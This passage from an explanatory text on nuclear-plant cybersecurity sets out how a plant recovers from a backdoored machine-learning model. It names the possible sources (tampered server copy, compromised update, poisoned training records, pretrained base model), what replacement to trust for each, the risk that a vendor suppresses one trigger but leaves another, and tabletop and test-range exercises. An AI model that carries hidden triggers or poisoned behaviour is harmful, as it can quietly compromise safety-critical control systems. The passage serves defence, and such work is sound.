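|---|---|---|
| On the plant's server | The offline copy of the approved release, on a clean server | Its hash matches the signed release record |
| In the latest update | The previous version | Evidence shows that the vendor built it before the intruder got in |
| In the training records | A newly trained model | The vendor has removed the false records and started again from weights that never learned from them |
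| In the pretrained model | A replacement trained from a different base model | It shares neither weights nor suspect data with the old one |
| Nobody knows | Nothing yet | The plant has no basis for trusting any version |

An older version may also contain the backdoor. If the backdoor came from the pretrained model, even the first version had it. A replacement has to pass all the receiving checks, plus a new test based on the readings that exposed the flaw. Passing the new test alone isn't enough, since the vendor might have suppressed one trigger and left another. In the meantime, the plant can use the simple bearing formulas it asked the vendor to supply, after refitting them to readings its own staff have checked.

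The plant practises these procedures before an incident occurs. Benjamin and Hoff suggest tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack to check whether they know their roles. Staff can practise more realistically on a test range like the one Neal (2020) describes at Canadian Nuclear Laboratories. It combines real control hardware with a simulated boiler, so staff can try out detection and incident response without risking a reactor. Even a cheap exercise can uncover a problem, such as an encrypted backup that nobody can open because the only person who knew the password has retired.
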